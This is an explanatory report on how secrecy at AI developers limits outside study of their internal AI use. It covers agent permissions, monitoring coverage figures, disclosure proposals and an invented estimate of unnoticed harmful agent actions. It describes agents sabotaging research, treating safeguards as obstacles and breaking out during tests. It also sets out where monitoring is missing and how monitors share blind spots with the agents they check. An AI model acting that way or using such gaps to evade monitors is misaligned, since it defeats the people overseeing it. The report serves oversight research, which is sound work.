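# How secrecy at AI developers has limited outside research on the risks of their internal AI use

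## What is internal AI use, and why is it hard to study from outside?

A few companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, train the most capable AI models. They sell access to their models and also use them internally to write software, run experiments, prepare training data and test other models. Internal use, which much of the literature calls internal deployment, is a developer's use of AI models for its own work, whether or not it also offers those models to the public.

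AI agents now do much of this work. These are AI models that have tools and carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company at any one time in August 2026. By November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) took both figures from the developers' own announcements.

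Staff often work with a model well before anyone else can. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, one of the few such intervals that Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) could document in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* (2026) relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen unnamed sources, that the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic are far more capable than the public ones.

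### Access or task: two definitions

Researchers disagree about what counts as internal AI use. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system "available for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same words. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead counts any model that does "privileged tasks" inside the company, meaning tasks that materially shape its research, development or operational infrastructure. These include AI research, generating training data, model evaluations, safety research and maintaining core computing systems.

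An engineer at an AI company might use a model the company already sells to the public to rewrite part of the code that will train the model's successor. Defining internal use by exclusive access excludes this case, because the public can use the model too, but defining it by privileged task includes it. Charnock and colleagues argue that it should be included, because a hidden flaw in the training code does the same damage whether or not the model is on sale, and the public has the same interest in knowing how much freedom the model had and who checked its work.

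A defender of the exclusive definition could argue that the engineer's version, which is connected to private code, is a different system from the one the public rents, and that only the company has it. Stix and colleagues write about AI systems, meaning a model together with such things as its prompts and the databases it draws on. Kwon and Casper seem to need this reading, since their opening example is Claude Code, a programming tool that Anthropic also sells. But under this reading, somebody has to decide how much a company must change a public product before it counts as a new, internal one, and outsiders rarely have the information to do that.

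The difference could matter in law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a developer may not use a newly trained model to help build a more capable one. His rule restricts which tasks the model may do. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) proposes adding a condition about access, requiring the developer to release the model to the public for the length of the wait. Every model that helps to build a successor would then already be public, so a regulator who counted only models exclusive to their developer would miss all of them.

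Models that only their developer can use should have their own name, and Charnock and colleagues suggest "unreleased models". Outsiders find it especially hard to judge what the most advanced unreleased model can do, and therefore what someone who stole it could do with it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) draws the line in a third place, between research, in which staff train and test models inside sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), and internal deployment, in which employees use models "for practical work". The agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026 were being tested at the time. Under OpenAI's definitions, that was research, so a count of "internal deployment" incidents would omit the break-in.

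### A coding agent with an employee's credentials

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to find out why a training run is slow. The agent reads the code, edits a file, tests the change with a short run on the company's computing cluster, reads the log, edits again and submits the result. It has to log in to the company's systems to do all this, and the easiest way is to let it use the engineer's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that identify her.

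An agent's permissions are what it is technically able to read, change or run inside the company, and this agent now has the engineer's. She asked for a faster training run, but her credentials may also give it access to other teams' code, the weights of an unreleased model (the numbers that make up the trained model) or the settings of the software that monitors agents. Stix and colleagues sort permissions into reading, writing and executing, and warn that an internal system might have all three over its own weights, training or oversight, or over those of its successor. They explain that a company might allow this because an agent with more permissions can do harder work, which is valuable in a race with competitors.

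Researchers writing in 2025 had no public evidence of what permissions developers gave their internal AI systems. A year and a half later, Pistillo and colleagues expected agents that take over parts of AI research to receive permissions like an employee's.

Monitoring means recording what agents do and having people or other models check it. Typically, the company keeps a transcript of the agent's work, a second model flags anything suspicious in it, and people review some of the flags. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of them. From these figures, Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people review at most about one in a million of all transcripts.

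That ratio alone does not prove that the monitoring fails, since most transcripts are presumably routine. Whether it fails depends on how many harmful actions the monitors miss. To measure that, a researcher would need the transcripts, the monitors and the company's consent to plant test cases. The measurement is harder when an agent uses an engineer's credentials, because the company's records will attribute the agent's actions to the engineer unless the company labels them separately.

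### How internal use differs from public use

Kwon and Casper compare the two by configuration, access and tasks, and then by what outsiders can see.

| | Public use | Internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Training to refuse harmful requests, content filters, usage restrictions | Fewer safeguards; sometimes "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request; tools for running code and starting training runs |
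| Access | Metered and logged, through a fixed interface with limited permissions | Some staff can rewrite the model's standing instructions, connect it to other tools or let one AI system direct others |
| Tasks | Services for customers, with little reach into the company's own data | AI research, analysis of detailed user data, business strategy |
| Traces for outsiders | User reports, press coverage, independent tests, scrutiny by competitors | Almost none unless the developer discloses them |

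The same model can carry quite different risks depending on how it is used. Engineers at the developer use agents to run commands on its servers, which a customer's chatbot cannot do.

The claim that safeguards are weaker inside companies is less certain than the table suggests. Stix and colleagues reason from incentives. Safeguards often reduce a model's ability, and a company has less reputation at stake with its employees than with its customers. They call the comparison speculative because they can't see inside the companies. OpenAI's account of November 2026 points partly the other way. The company wrote that it monitors all internal deployments that use tools, but it claimed only "most" for internal and external settings combined. An internal agent might therefore refuse less than a public one but be monitored more closely. Only OpenAI can currently confirm this.

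Internal systems are also hard to study because they keep changing. A public model has a name, a version and a release date, so one researcher can repeat another's test. Inside the company, staff can retrain a system, connect it to new tools or combine it with other systems at any time, with no release to mark the change. Measurements taken a month apart may therefore be of different systems.

When a public model misbehaves, users complain, journalists write about it, and anyone with an account can try to reproduce the fault. If a developer's internal agent quietly removes a safety check from the training code, the evidence is in the company's logs. Outsiders are likely to notice only if an agent affects something outside the company. Otherwise, they learn what the developer chooses to publish. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where American inspectors work on site with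 live monitoring data, and with drug companies, which must submit trial protocols to the regulator before and during testing.

Outside researchers can learn a good deal about how a model tends to behave by sending its public version thousands of requests through an API, the interface that other programs use to reach it. But they cannot use these tests to examine the permissions that agents have inside the company, the monitors that watch those agents, or a stronger model that the company has not released.

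### The risks

Five risks recur both in Stix and colleagues and in Charnock and colleagues' paper on disclosure:

- An agent may act against its instructions, because training gave it a goal that its developer did not intend or because it pursues a task so hard that it treats a safeguard as an obstacle.
- An agent that does research may sabotage it, by altering results, steering staff towards dead ends or corrupting the data that will train the next model.
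- A foreign state, a criminal group or a competitor may steal a model that the developer has never released.
- An employee may misuse a model that lacks the public safeguards, for instance to mount a cyberattack, or may tamper with training so that later models stay loyal to that employee.
- A few people with sole access to the strongest systems may gather economic or political power that nobody outside the company can see or check.

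Theft and the concentration of power are most worrying when a model is exclusive to its developer. The risk of sabotage depends on the model's task, because a public model with access to training code can carry out sabotage as well as a secret one can. Researchers who define internal use as the use of exclusive systems will therefore miss some of the opportunities for sabotage. If they count only privileged tasks, they may overlook a powerful model that a handful of executives use for something else.

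Sabotage may also be the hardest to detect. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, a piece of journalism from July 2026, compares it to the tobacco industry's misleading studies of smoking, because small distortions are hard to notice when nobody knows beforehand what an honest experiment would have found.

### Who could study them

Academics and nonprofit researchers without inside access work from public models and from what developers publish, including system cards and risk reports. System cards accompany a model and describe its tests and safeguards. In risk reports, developers assess the dangers of their own models, including the dangers of using them internally. These researchers can publish without anyone's approval, but they cannot verify what developers report. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate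 the risks of its internal models if no outside party can verify the report. They think the incentive to do so is weak because regulators could later hold the written record against the company. Regulators could do that only if they eventually learned that the report was wrong.

Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that study a developer's models or practices by agreement with it. They include METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) recounts that, until recently, these evaluators often saw only the final version of a model shortly before its release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of their tests ran through an API. An API test of the engineer's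 coding agent would show how well the model writes code and perhaps whether it cheats. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with access to internal systems and staff, could test the agent's actual permissions and see whether the monitors react. METR carried out the first such placement, at Anthropic, in March 2026.

Evaluators have to negotiate for this access, and the developer can attach conditions. When OpenAI announced assessments by four organisations in November 2026, it kept the right in many cases to approve each member of the research teams and to choose which staff they could speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of the four, Apollo Research, had published *AI Behind Closed Doors* the year before, based on public documents. An organisation that starts without access can therefore gain some,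 but take on obligations to the company it studies in the process.

Developers' own staff are best placed to study internal AI use. They can read the transcripts, look up what permissions an agent had on a given day, and run experiments on models that nobody outside the company has used. Their employer decides how much of this work to publish, and an outside researcher who doubts a result usually cannot repeat the work.

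## What have developers kept private about their own AI use, and for what reasons?

Before 2025, developers published information mainly when they released a model. Several had promised the Biden White House that they would "publish reports for all new significant model public releases". The promise did not cover models used only inside the company. Even for public models, reports were sometimes late or missing. In May 2025, Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* noted that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety test results, and that OpenAI had issued no system card for GPT-4.1. In 2024, many developers also stopped disclosing how much computing power they used to train their models, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026).

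Researchers began to specify what they wanted to know. In June 2025, METR published *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, described in METR's *Updates* as covering "information relevant for visibility into frontier AI risk". In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics of how far AI has taken over AI research and how well people still oversee it. Charnock and colleagues then drew up 15 questions about internal use, sorted into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. They cite METR's 2025 work when they ask who inside a company can use its strongest models and whether employees have a channel for reporting risks.

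### Capabilities

Charnock and colleagues ask how a developer's internal models relate to its public ones, how the internal models score on a few benchmarks close to AI research, and where their abilities differ sharply from those of the public models. They also ask how the company divides its internal computing power between models that do privileged tasks and other models. Before 2025, outsiders had little information beyond benchmark scores for released models.

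Anthropic published detailed benchmark results for Claude Mythos Preview, including a large jump in cyberattack ability, while the model was still unreleased. But as Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Anthropic had made the model available internally at least six weeks before announcing it.

Benchmark scores are also becoming less useful. RE-Bench compares agents with human experts on machine-learning research tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of long programming tasks. Charnock and colleagues recommend both but warn that the strongest models may soon score too high for either benchmark to distinguish them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies.

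Outsiders still don't know how far the best internal model is ahead of the best public one on a given day, or how much computing power the internal model gets. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic has disclosed that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026, and about 12% of the part that went to AI-driven research. Neither percentage shows the total, or how much of it went to unreleased models.

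### Usage

Before 2025, outsiders had hardly any figures on which tasks developers' internal models did, how long the models worked without human steering, or what share of changes to the training software a human expert reviewed.

Developers have since disclosed more about the tasks they use AI for than about other aspects of their use. Anthropic surveyed its engineers and researchers and found that they used Claude most often to fix errors in code and to learn how existing code works. OpenAI disclosed, in a passage that Charnock and colleagues quote, that its research team had used its coding agent Codex "to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases". This is a privileged task because a mistake could end up in the next model.

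Outsiders know something about the tools, because Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Antigravity are also public products. They know much less about which company systems the internal versions can reach, and they lack a full count of the agents. Mint reports that Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 at any one time covers only its "most-used internal platform", so it does not include any that run elsewhere in the company.

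Charnock and colleagues ask only for the order of magnitude of unsupervised run lengths (seconds, minutes, hours or days). The public has individual examples instead of this estimate. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which nine agents worked on an open-ended safety research problem for 800 hours in total, or roughly 89 hours each. The experiment cost about $18,000. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap Anthropic had set, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. Anthropic chose to publish this experiment, so it is a poor guide to how long the company's agents usually run unsupervised.

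METR's finding that Mythos Preview can handle tasks of at least 16 hours doesn't show how long companies let their agents run either. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to complete it. An agent might finish such a task in one hour, or a company might let it run for three days.

The share of training-code changes that people review is still unknown. Anthropic has published a related estimate, but it concerns product code and review by a model. The company looked back at incidents on its public chatbot and estimated that automatic review by Claude could have stopped roughly one in three of the underlying bugs before release, The Decoder reports. A percentage for human review would need a definition of "review", because, as Chan and colleagues note, one company may count a quick glance where another counts only a detailed audit.

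### Safety mitigations

Charnock and colleagues ask what safeguards surround a company's internal models, whether the company has tried to defeat those safeguards, and how the models score on tests for misaligned behaviour. Several developers publish such scores in their system cards. Until 2026, they said far less about how they monitored their own agents at work.

IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) called OpenAI's March 2026 post a "rare look" at the subject. OpenAI described a monitor, built on its GPT-5.4 Thinking model, that reads an agent's actions and written reasoning after each session ends and sends suspicious cases to people. The company said the monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. Most of the rest came from custom or local setups.

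In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a monitor checks every action by agents on its main internal platform before it takes effect, usually within seconds. The company analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August, and the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 that month. A second system examines the record afterwards.

A monitor that reviews a session after it ends can't stop an agent from deleting a file, and one that must decide within seconds has access to only the beginning of a plan that unfolds over days. Neither company's coverage figure shows how many harmful actions its monitor missed, or how many of the 21,000 actions Anthropic blocked were harmless. METR reported weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026 and in OpenAI's in October.

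### Governance

Governance covers which uses of internal models a company forbids, who may use them, what rules staff must follow, and how the company responds to alarming behaviour and revises its rules. This category had the longest public record before 2025, because developers had been publishing safety policies since 2023. By February 2025, METR could list policies from eight companies. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked developers' safety efforts, told Transformer that most were "inadequate, barely better than nothing".

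More recent documents describe some concrete steps. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back for 24 hours of alignment tests before deploying it widely inside the company. OpenAI has published its policy on how employees can raise concerns and described the teams that handle alerts from its monitors. Information on how many people can use an unreleased model, and how senior they are, is harder to find.

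The developers' main published figures also leave out what their AI agents are permitted to do. Chan and colleagues propose that each company keep a list of the actions its agents may take, such as modifying production code, starting a training run or opening sensitive data, with the level of human approval each action requires. Companies must already have made these decisions to run agents at all, so compiling the list should be fairly easy. But Chan and colleagues warn that practice may differ from the list if managers grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them. To check for this, an outsider would need a sample of the logs as well as the list.

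### Why outsiders can't compare or check the published figures

Developers' voluntary figures look precise, but nearly every one counts something different.

| Developer and date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Over 80% | Merged code (code accepted into the company's software) that Claude wrote |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | Code that contributors merged per day, compared with 2021–2024 |
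| Anthropic, August 2026 | 26% | AI research and development work that Claude "leads" |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | About 30,000 | Agents working at any one time on the main internal platform |
| Google, early 2026 and April 2026 | 50%, then 75% | New code at Google that AI generated |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | 99.9% | Internal coding traffic that its monitor covers |

Anthropic's 80% and Google's 75% are hard to compare because Google employs programmers on search, maps and phones as well as AI models, so its percentage describes a much wider range of work. Neither company gives a separate figure for the code that trains models, which matters most for the risk of sabotage. The companies may also credit authorship differently. Chan and colleagues point out that people and AI systems often write parts of the same output, and that a company may need special software to track who wrote which part.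 If an agent drafts a function and an engineer rewrites half of it, one company could reasonably count the function as AI-written and another as human-written.

These numbers change meaning as people repeat them. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) corrected a widely shared post that presented a share of code as a share of staff. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, says 6% to 12% of computing resources go to "safety monitoring". Mint and Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, give the same percentages for safety work in general, which is a much broader category. Raj also reports Anthropic's caution that computing power is an imperfect measure of attention to safety, since safety research can take a lot of people's time but little computing.

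The 26% figure is the most carefully defined. Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of the task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the company's AI research work had reached AL3 or higher by August, so at least 64% was at AL3, one step below "leads". The 26% therefore depends heavily on where a rater draws the line between close direction and supervision.

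Anthropic based these ratings on internal messages and documents, and acknowledged that its own models did the rating. It reported a rise from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Much of that rise is probably real, given how quickly the models improved. To find out how much of it is real, an outsider would have to rate a sample of the same records, which are among the company's most confidential.

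Estimates of productivity are even harder to reconcile. Anthropic called the eightfold increase in code "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The Decoder reports that in a March 2026 survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview had multiplied their output by four. (Charnock and colleagues give what appears to be the same result as a mean.) Anthropic thinks the real number is somewhat lower. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote in its August Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

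Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, reached a higher estimate from the eightfold figure. He assumed that a line of code today is as good and as wordy as a line from before 2025, and applied several standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with him. Both estimates could be right, because researchers who get twice as much done may still have to wait for computing time to run experiments, so the company's research as a whole would speed up less than their individual output. Anthropic reports that Claude's code is now about as good as its engineers', which would support the part of Kwa's assumption about quality, but only Anthropic can inspect the code to check whether the assumption holds.

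METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the staff survey's sample size and the wording and coarseness of its questions, and objected that Anthropic had summarised its evidence. It also said that people answer surveys of this kind unreliably.

Developers also have motives to distort their figures. One that fears government intervention could understate how much it has automated, as Chan and colleagues note, while one that wants to impress investors could overstate it. Chan and colleagues also suggest that outside organisations collect the data under a common protocol. That would make the figures comparable, but somebody would still have to decide how to respond to them, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that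 the metrics come without a threshold above which automation is excessive. Many of the metrics also lag, so the automation has already happened by the time a number looks alarming.

### The case for secrecy, and the replies

Developers keep details of their own AI use private partly to protect trade secrets. A developer that finds a better way to use AI in research can gain months on its competitors, but it loses that lead once they copy the method. Charnock and colleagues accept that describing internal tasks can reveal where in the training process a company uses its models, or give competitors new ideas. Disclosing which family an internal model belongs to can reveal a new training run long before release. A breakdown of how a company uses its computing power can show which research it is prioritizing.

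The proposed remedies are delayed disclosure and summaries. A developer could tell auditors and regulators immediately which family a model belongs to, and tell the public a little later. It could say publicly that it uses agents to generate training data without explaining how, and report shares of computing power without totals. Anthropic's 6% figure for safety is a disclosure of this kind, which suggests that companies can accept this method.

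Delayed disclosure works better for trade secrets, which often lose their value with time, than for warnings. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that the public deserves to hear about new abilities closer to when a company notices them, so that people have more time to prepare. If a company waits six weeks to disclose that a model can carry out cyberattacks, defenders lose six weeks of preparation unless the company warns them privately.

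Publishing some figures could do harm by influencing competitors, even if the figures reveal no methods. If one company announces that it has moved much of its computing power from serving customers to internal research, others may feel forced to do the same, and all of them end up automating faster than they would have chosen. Charnock and colleagues recommend reporting such figures confidentially to regulators, or to third parties under non-disclosure agreements. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the data in confidence and perhaps combine it into industry-wide totals. But there are so few developers that each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn something about the rest.

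Charnock and colleagues concede that transparency could intensify the race, but call the risk minimal because regulators and third parties would oversee each company better. This reply is weak because good oversight of four companies doesn't stop each of them from speeding up when it sees the others do so. A better reply is that competitors already receive plenty of signals from press leaks and the developers' own announcements. At least one company in the race has considered such disclosure worthwhile. Anthropic published its 26% figure while OpenAI was openly pursuing an automated researcher, and said it did so because "the public needs more information", Ghaffary reports.

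A detailed account of how a company monitors its agents could help a thief, a disloyal employee or a misaligned model avoid the monitors. As a small example, OpenAI disclosed in its post that the unmonitored remainder is mostly in bespoke or local setups. Researchers need that information to judge the 99.9% figure, but it also shows an employee who wants to misuse a model where monitoring is missing.

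Charnock and colleagues argue that a company can safely describe how it trains a model to behave well, since this rarely exposes a specific weakness. They recommend sharing details of the monitors and filters meant to catch violations with trusted outsiders through encrypted channels, and giving the public a redacted version. In return, the company gets free expertise. For example, a METR employee who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring found several vulnerabilities that the company could then fix.

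Confidential sharing also gives attackers more places to steal the information from. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had taken one of its keys for accessing public models and had later systematically probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Still, a nonprofit that holds several developers' security details is an attractive target, and it probably has less money for defense than the developers do. Banks accept a similar risk when they share information with auditors, so the risk is more a reason to share carefully than to keep the information secret.

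**Reputation.** A company may fear criticism if it reveals that agents work for days with little supervision, that its safeguards failed a test, or that employees have no protected way to report a danger. Charnock and colleagues concede more on this reason for secrecy than on any other. High-level summaries and confidential reviews reduce the public embarrassment, but they "cannot remove the risk that regulators or third parties find internal practices concerning". Charnock and colleagues make a similar concession about safety mitigations.

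In the other three arguments, disclosure could harm people outside the company or reduce the company's reward for innovation. In this one, the company withholds information because it is unflattering, and such information is often what outsiders most need. Charnock and colleagues reply that a developer gains in the long run by finding its problems early. But a developer can gain from finding a problem early without disclosing it.

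Charnock and colleagues take a more defensible version of the reputational argument from METR, which is that a company may stop looking closely if it has to publish whatever it finds. A confidential review could therefore uncover more than a public one. But the public benefits from a confidential finding only if the company acts on it or a regulator intervenes.

### Which facts are sensitive, and which are merely unpublished

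The four arguments apply more to some facts than to others. Chan and colleagues rate each of their 14 metrics by how feasible it is to collect and how sensitive it is to share. Ten of these metrics relate to the inventory above.

| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research benchmarks | High | Low |
| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | High | Low |
| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
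| Share of planted sabotage that oversight catches | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Spending on computing as a share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| Defects in AI-generated work, by level of review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Permission lists | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Computing power by activity | Moderate to high | High |
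| AI involvement in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |

The first two rows list information that developers already publish. Both kinds are easy to produce, reveal little and often make good advertising. Chan and colleagues expect companies with strong benchmark results to share them for marketing and recruitment, and warn that weak results may go unreported. The public record is therefore skewed towards harmless and flattering facts, even if every number in it is accurate.

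A company that schedules training runs months ahead must track its computing power closely, and one that runs thousands of agents must have decided what they may do. The effort of compiling a breakdown of computing power or a list of permissions therefore can't explain why outsiders lack them. Either the information is sensitive or nobody has made the company publish it. Chan and colleagues think a broad statement would be less sensitive than a detailed list. A company could say, for instance, whether its agents can change production code without approval.

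For some other items, the main obstacle is that the information may not exist. To report how often AI-generated work is faulty, a company has to label the work, record who reviewed it and wait for the faults to appear. To track how researchers spend their time, it would have to run software that monitors their screens, and employees could reasonably object. Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't analysed how much staff and time their proposals would require. They expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company first inventories its internal models. They suggest a new report every 90 days or whenever internal use changes significantly.

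Because companies face real trade-offs, Charnock and colleagues name four disclosures that they would put first:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond to them;
- how the abilities of its internal models differ from those of public ones;
- what safeguards apply to internal models;
- what proportion of changes to its training software a human expert reviews, and by what method.

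The fourth item would supply a number that nobody outside the developers now has, and Charnock and colleagues see minimal downside to disclosing it. They are more cautious about a fuller version that would also track the defects found, writing in an appendix that those data might expose gaps in oversight and may belong in private summaries to regulators. If so, an academic studying whether human review keeps pace with AI-written training code would know how much of the code people review, but only the regulator would know how many defects they found. Maheshwari and colleagues similarly intend their indicators of insider threats mainly for confidential submission.

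## How does missing information stop a research project?

Suppose an academic with no ties to any developer wants to estimate how often AI agents inside AI companies take harmful actions that nobody notices, such as deleting a safety check from training code or sending confidential files outside the company. When Chan and colleagues surveyed the evidence in March 2026, they wrote that it was unclear how often errors introduced by AI escape human review.

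A researcher can probably publish something no matter what developers withhold. But each missing fact makes her more likely to switch to a question she can answer without it, and that question usually isn't about a real company.

### Choosing the question

Before spending a year studying a company's internal AI agents, a researcher needs to know whether they could do serious damage. If the agents can only read a few folders, there is little to study. Developers haven't published lists of what their agents are allowed to do, so she would have to start the project without knowing this.

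Researchers who lack internal company data can choose safer topics. Chan and colleagues recommend that outside organisations start by using public sources to estimate how many researchers a company employs and how it divides its computing power. They leave it to the companies to provide permission lists and counts of AI systems' attempts to subvert research. This is sensible advice, but researchers who need a finished paper will tend to follow it and study things like headcounts, which don't show what agents do unobserved.

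### Building a realistic model

An outside researcher who goes ahead without the missing information has to build a small copy of the company's workplace, with an agent, some code, a set of tools and a monitor. She has to guess which tools the real agents have, how long they work alone and how much of their work the monitor reads. Her guesses can decide the result. For example, if the agent in her copy can't reach the training code, it will never sabotage that code, even though the same agent might do so at the company.

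A developer could help an outside researcher by reproducing part of its environment for her. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues warn that she might still be unable to verify that the copy matches the original. Even an accurate copy would soon go out of date, because internal systems keep changing. While working inside Anthropic, METR found a flaw in the monitoring that it called "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. A copy built from public documents would probably lack that flaw, so the monitoring would look better in her tests than it was.

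Businesses that build on developers' models have a similar problem. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) discuss component safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that one part of a larger system is safe enough. Customers could use a safety case for the AI model when arguing that they can control the whole system, but developers don't currently make these available. Academics could also use them to test developers' stated assumptions instead of inventing their own.

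### Measuring: an invented example

She now needs numbers. She can break the estimate into four parts:

Unnoticed harmful actions a month = agent runs × share with sensitive permissions × rate of harmful action × share missed

A run is one task from start to finish. The ranges below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic and describe no real company.

| Number | Invented range | Highest divided by lowest |
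|---|---|---|
| Agent runs a month | 100,000 to 10 million | 100 |
| Share with sensitive permissions | 1% to 50% | 50 |
| Rate of harmful action per run | One in a million to one in a thousand | 1,000 |
| Share of harmful actions missed | 5% to 50% | 10 |
| Unnoticed harmful actions a month | 0.00005 to 2,500 | 50 million |

The range runs from one unnoticed harmful action about every 1,700 years to more than 80 a day.

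The four numbers are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once, so this overstates the uncertainty somewhat. She could instead draw each number at random from its range, treating equal ratios as equally likely (so that a value between 100,000 and 1 million runs is as likely as one between 1 million and 10 million). About nine in ten of her results would then fall between 0.004 and 32 a month. The top of that range is still roughly 8,000 times the bottom, so she could not tell a regulator whether there is a problem.

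Now suppose the developer discloses the exact number of runs, 1 million, and the exact share with sensitive permissions, 10%. The result then lies between 0.005 and 50 a month, or between once in 17 years and more than once a day. The disclosure has narrowed the range 5,000-fold, but the upper bound is still 10,000 times the lower one.

A count of the harmful actions that the company caught would help the researcher more. If monitors and reviewers miss between 5% and 50% of harmful actions, they miss between about 0.05 and 1 for every one they catch. A company that caught 20 in a month would therefore have missed between about one and 20. She can narrow the uncertainty to this factor of 19 without knowing the number of runs or the permissions. The method fails for any kind of harm that the monitors cannot detect at all, because the company will report zero cases of it.

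Pistillo and colleagues infer from Anthropic's statements that agents on its most-used internal platform produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, more than 20 times the top of the invented range. What counts as a transcript is also unclear. If the agent decisions that Anthropic analysed in August 2026 numbered little more than a billion, each transcript would contain only two to five of them, which is surprisingly few for agents that work over many steps. Perhaps most transcripts are short, or the two figures cover different traffic.

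OpenAI's numbers are closer to the example. According to IT Brief UK, the company monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. That is one alert for every 10,000 to 100,000 runs, which is within the example's invented range for harmful actions. But these figures don't narrow the range much, because many of the alerts came from deliberate tests, some may have been false alarms, and any harmful actions the monitor missed produced no alert.

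OpenAI also said that its monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, according to IT Brief UK. How much this shows about the share of cases the monitor misses depends on the number of reports. A monitor that misses a quarter of all cases would still catch ten out of ten about 6% of the time, but if it caught 300 out of 300, a miss rate much above 1% would be unlikely. Employees also tend to report what is easy to notice, so even 300 reports would be weak evidence about subtle cases.

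Planting errors would give better evidence of how often human reviewers miss failures. Apollo Research has inserted failures into records of real agent work to see what automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI miss. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at Apollo, know of no published equivalent for the people who review what the monitors flag. Anthropic acknowledged that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. Secrecy is therefore only part of the problem, since the developers may not know that rate either and would have to run a new test to find out.

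Other industries run such tests routinely. American airport security adds fake images of weapons to screeners' X-ray displays and records how often they spot them. Pistillo and colleagues propose a similar test for AI companies, with flaws planted across all agent activity. They caution that both people and models behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results would probably be too favourable.

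The researcher has to get each number wherever she can find it. When she multiplies them, she assumes they are independent, meaning that agents misbehave equally often whatever their permissions, and that reviewers miss the same share of harmful actions whatever the agent, the type of harm or the month. There are several reasons to doubt this.

Companies may give sensitive permissions to the agents that do the longest and hardest work, where more can go wrong. Suppose a company has 1 million runs a month, 10% of them with sensitive permissions, and ten harmful actions in total. A researcher who assumes that harmful actions are equally likely in all runs would expect one of the ten to occur in a sensitive run. If all ten do, her estimate is ten times too low. The estimate could also be too high if the company watches its most sensitive runs more closely.

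Monitors may also share blind spots with the agents they check, especially if both use the same model. A monitor would then be especially likely to miss the mistakes its agent makes most often.

Finally, a larger share of harmful actions may go unnoticed in the months when they are most common. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that if an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reviewing about 50 a week, the backlog would take years to clear. A company could presumably speed up reviews in an emergency, but the unnoticed share would still rise, so an average taken over quiet months would be too low.

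### Having others repeat it

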